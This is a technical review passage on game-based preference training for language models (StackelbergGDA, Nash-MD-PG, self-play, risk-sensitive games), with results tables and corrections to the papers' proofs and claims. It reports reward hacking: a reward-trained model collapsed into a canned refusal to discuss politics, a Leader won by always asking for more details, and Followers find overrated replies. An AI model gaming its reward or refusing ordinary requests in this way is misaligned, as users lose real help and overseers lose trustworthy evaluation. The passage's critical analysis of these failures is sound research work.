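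s(y) = −τ_F log Σ ν(y′) exp(−P(y,y′)/τ_F),

and its best policy is proportional to μ(y) exp(s(y)/τ_L). (The published proof leaves the Follower's penalty out of this score. Including it changes the formula, but the solution is still unique.)

The score s(y) is a soft minimum. As τ_F approaches zero, it approaches y's worst-case win probability against the replies ν can produce, and as τ_F grows, it approaches y's average win probability against ν. If ν gives A, B and C equal probability in the three-group population, A has the highest score when τ_F is below about 0.47, and B, the Borda winner, has the highest score above that. The Leader's own penalty also affects how often it plays A. If μ is also uniform, the Leader plays A 50% of the time when both penalties have strength 0.1, and 99.3% of the time when both are 0.01.

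Pásztor and colleagues used a penalty strength of τ_F = 0.001 in their main small-model experiments. Even with a penalty this small, the guarantee may be loose when responses are long. Under the inequality s(y) ≤ P(y,y′) + τ_F log(1/ν(y′)), the score s(y) can overstate the probability that y beats y′, and the possible overstatement grows as y′ becomes less likely under the starting model. If that model would produce y′ with probability e^(−200), which is plausible for a reply of a few hundred words, the overstatement can be as large as 0.2.

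### Training both players at different speeds

The training algorithm, StackelbergGDA, updates both players by gradient steps. The Follower learns κ times faster than the Leader so that its replies keep up with the Leader's changes. One language model plays both roles to save memory.

1. The model receives a prompt and writes the Leader's response.
2. It receives the prompt, that response and an instruction to improve the answer, and writes the Follower's reply.
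3. The preference model estimates the probability that the first response beats the second.
4. One update makes the Leader's response more likely if it did well and the Follower's reply more likely if it did well, with the Follower's part multiplied by κ.

If each policy is a table of probabilities, the objective is concave in the Leader's policy and convex in the Follower's. Pásztor and colleagues cite a known result that, in this case, the players' policies, averaged over all gradient steps, come within ε of equilibrium after on the order of 1/ε² steps. The latest policies may keep moving around the equilibrium without converging to it.

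Faster convergence results for the latest policies don't apply here for two reasons. The gradient of the Kullback-Leibler penalty is unbounded as a probability approaches zero, and the objective weights the Follower's penalty for replies to y by π(y), which can be tiny. The paper instead says that the Kullback-Leibler penalty is not strongly convex in the Euclidean norm, but it is.

Even the guarantee for average policies does not cover the language-model version. The objective is no longer concave-convex as a function of a neural network's parameters, and averaging parameters is not the same as averaging policies. A designer could approximate the average policy by saving many checkpoints and choosing one at random for each prompt, but this would bring back the randomness the method is meant to avoid.

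### Small models, scored by the preference model that trained them

For the main comparison, Pásztor and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, with StackelbergGDA, with the standard reward-based method RLOO, and with Nash-MD-PG, which Munos and colleagues designed to find the penalized von Neumann winner. Each number below is the average win rate of the row model against the column model.

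| | Starting model | Reward-trained | Nash-trained | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained | 59.3% | – | 39.3% | 38.7% |
| Nash-trained | 72.1% | 60.7% | – | 49.7% |
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% | – |
| Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 60.5% |

The preference model that scored these comparisons also supplied the feedback during training, and Pásztor and colleagues used its scores to choose the learning rate and other settings. The results are therefore a fair test of how well each method optimized that preference model, but they don't show that people would prefer the responses.

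A reply can win under the preference model without being a good answer. The reward-trained model had collapsed into giving one canned reply, an apology that it couldn't discuss political topics, yet the preference model preferred this to the starting model's answers 59% of the time. The canned reply won 89% of comparisons on complexity and 85% on verbosity, where lower scores count as better, but only 32% on helpfulness. The Leader's 61% win rate against the reward-trained model was therefore measured against a canned apology, and is weak evidence of how the Leader would do against competently trained reward-based models.

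StackelbergGDA can also exploit the preference model. When Pásztor and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at κ = 1, the Leader beat the starting model 85% of the time, the highest score of any setting they tried at that size. It did so by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details. At κ = 5, the Leader's win rate was 72%.

The tie with the Nash-trained model also leaves open whether maximin training achieved its aim. The maximin winner should do better than a von Neumann policy against a rival that sees its response before answering. Pásztor and colleagues had all four models try to improve on one another's answers, which partly tests this.

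| Model writing the improved answer | Win rate over the Nash-trained model's answer | Win rate over the Leader's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.3% | 36.2% |
| Reward-trained | 36.9% | 36.0% |
| Nash-trained | 49.3% | 47.6% |
| StackelbergGDA's Follower | 60.0% | 60.6% |

The Leader's answers were barely harder to beat than the Nash-trained model's. They were slightly easier to beat for the Follower, the strongest rival, perhaps because the Follower had trained against them. A stronger test would be to train a new Follower against each finished model.

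The Leader fell behind the Nash-trained model at larger sizes, losing to it 62% of the time with 1.5 billion parameters and 64% with 3 billion. The Follower roughly tied with the Nash-trained model at both sizes. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that a different κ could narrow the Leader's gap but might make the Follower worse.

### What the Follower is for

The Follower did best in most of these comparisons, but the Leader has the maximin guarantee. In the three-group population, the Leader gives A and the Follower replies with C, which beats A 60% of the time. C has the lowest worst-case win probability of the three because it loses to B 75% of the time. A designer who shows users only the Follower's reply would therefore give them the least safe option.

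The Follower makes more sense if users can reject an answer and ask for another. Suppose the three groups are equal in size and each user wants their favourite response. After one answer from the Leader and two from the Follower, every user has seen all three responses. Three independent draws from the von Neumann winner would include a given user's favourite only 70% of the time.

Pásztor and colleagues tested this idea by treating each of the five attributes as one user's taste and comparing the best of N responses for that attribute. As N increased from 1 to 5, StackelbergGDA's average win rate over the starting model rose from 73.8% to 76.5%. The Nash-trained model's win rate fell slightly, from 72.6% to 71.8%, and the reward-trained model's fell from 59.4% to 33.8% because its repeated answers were identical. The same attribute models again scored the responses.

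### The test with eight billion parameters

In their larger experiment, Pásztor and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1, and used a 70-billion-parameter critic model for feedback during training. They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and IFEval. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. IFEval checks whether a response follows instructions that a program can verify.

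| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8 | 14.3 | 67.5 |
| Leader | 35.0 | 25.6 | 71.7 |
| Follower | 44.6 | 34.5 | 61.9 |
| Same starting model, direct preference optimization | 33.4 | 40.2 | 75.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.2 | 37.0 | 71.5 |

Training improved the Leader on all three measures. Pásztor and colleagues also claim substantially higher AlpacaEval win rates than direct preference optimization, but only the Follower's length-controlled win rate is substantially higher. The Leader's is higher by less than two points. Without the length correction, both players have lower win rates than direct preference optimization.

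The Follower follows instructions less reliably than the starting model does when answering directly, but training did not cause this drop. The starting model's IFEval score fell from 67.5 when it answered directly to 59.9 when it had to improve an earlier answer, and training raised the latter score to 61.9. Pásztor and colleagues suggest that the longer context may be responsible for the drop and propose adding a reward for verifiable instructions.

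This experiment is better evidence that the method produces good answers, but it doesn't show that the maximin objective is the reason. The direct-preference model learned from different responses and feedback, and the experiment didn't include a Nash-trained model with the same critic. AlpacaEval also measures performance against one baseline, whereas a maximin policy is supposed to do well against whichever rival is strongest. Xu and colleagues found that changing the baseline changes the ranking of models.

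### Self-play toward the von Neumann winner

Most game-based training aims for the von Neumann winner instead. Swamy and colleagues showed in 2024 that sparring needs only one learner. Because the game is symmetric, two copies that start from the same policy and make the same updates remain identical. A single policy can therefore generate several responses, and each response's reward is its win rate against the others. The guarantee applies to the average policy, as it does in ordinary sparring. In the three-group population, a policy that starts uniform first shifts towards B, which has the highest average win rate, then towards A as B becomes common, and then towards C.

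Swamy and colleagues tested their method on simulated control tasks. Nash-MD-PG applies a similar approach to language models by training the policy against a mixture of itself and its starting version.

Later methods try to make the latest policy converge, which would remove the need to store an average. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) first studies plain self-play with policy gradients and shows that it is equivalent to the existing method Online IPO. The latest policy converges with high probability, but the analysis also finds a possible stability problem in training. To address this, the paper uses a proximal-point method, which adds a temporary penalty for moving away from the current policy, solves this easier game approximately, and then repeats with the new policy as the centre of the penalty.

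With a uniform starting policy, a penalty strength of 0.1 and no other penalty, the first solution for the three-group population is the penalized equilibrium from the earlier example, whose worst-case win probability is 0.475. Centring the penalty on that solution and solving again gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.53, 0.26 and 0.21, which raises the worst case to 0.483. Further rounds bring it towards 0.50. Nash Prox is the practical version of this method for training language models. Unlike StackelbergGDA, it offers a guarantee for the latest policy, but the guarantee is for the von Neumann winner instead of the maximin winner.

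### Training against an uncertain preference model

StackelbergGDA and these self-play methods treat the learned preference model as correct. Unlike MaxMinLCB, they don't lower a win probability when it is estimated from little data. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy limits how far training can shift the policy toward unfamiliar responses, but it doesn't depend on how reliable the preference model is for those responses.

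A trained Follower makes errors in the preference model more dangerous. It searches for the reply with the highest predicted chance of beating the Leader, and this search tends to find replies that the preference model overrates. The Leader then learns to guard against replies that may be weak, and if the designer deploys the Follower, users receive the overrated replies.

Adding confidence bounds would also require two different Followers. One, used to train a cautious Leader, should choose the reply with the highest upper bound on its chance of winning. The other, used to improve answers for users, should choose the reply with the highest lower bound, so that it changes an answer only when there is good evidence that the new one is better.

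Horwitz and colleagues address a different kind of uncertainty with risk-sensitive preference games. In an ordinary preference game, a response's payoff is its average win probability against the opponent's responses. Risk-sensitive games replace this average with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, such as the average over the worst 30%.

Suppose the opponent plays the von Neumann winner in the three-group population, choosing responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Each response wins half its duels on average. But over the worst 30% of duels, A's average win probability is 0.40, B's is 0.35 and C's is 0.33, so a risk-averse learner moves towards A.

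In the most risk-averse case, the risk measure depends only on the worst outcome. If the opponent gives every response with positive probability, the score of response i becomes its worst-case win probability w(i). With a penalty of strength τ for moving away from a starting policy μ, the equilibrium policy is proportional to μ(i) exp(w(i)/τ). This is also the limit of the Leader's policy in the Stackelberg game as the Follower's penalty goes to zero. Risk-sensitive games therefore cover a range of objectives between the von Neumann winner and the maximin winner, and a designer can choose how much to protect against bad match-ups.

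Risk aversion means that the two players' payoffs no longer add up to a constant, which might seem to rule out training a single policy by self-play. Horwitz and colleagues prove that the two players still have the same equilibrium policy, so one model is enough. The proof uses the fact that adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the risk measure. (Their printed definition also requires the measure not to rise when every outcome improves, which contradicts this property. The sign in that requirement is presumably a mistake.)

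Horwitz and colleagues train with an extragradient method, which takes a trial step, recomputes the gradient there and uses that gradient for the real step. The latest policy converges quickly if the penalty for moving away from the starting policy is strong enough for the chosen risk measure. Risk estimates from a few sampled opponents are biased, so a second, faster-learning component tracks and corrects the bias. They report that their risk-averse policies had better safety win rates and no statistically significant loss in preference win rate.

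None of this accounts for errors in the preference model, because the learner is still trained as if the table P were correct. If the model wrongly gives a response a 90% chance of beating each rival, that response has no bad outcomes for a risk measure to penalize.

The framework could be adapted to deal with such errors. Horwitz and colleagues also allow risk aversion over a variable that can stand for different annotators or kinds of harm. A designer could let this variable range over preference models that fit the data about equally well. The lowest win probability across these models and the rivals would be a certified value of the kind that the lower-confidence-bound rule maximizes. This would work only if at least one of the models were close to the truth. An ensemble of networks trained on the same data may not include such a model, because its members can share the same errors.
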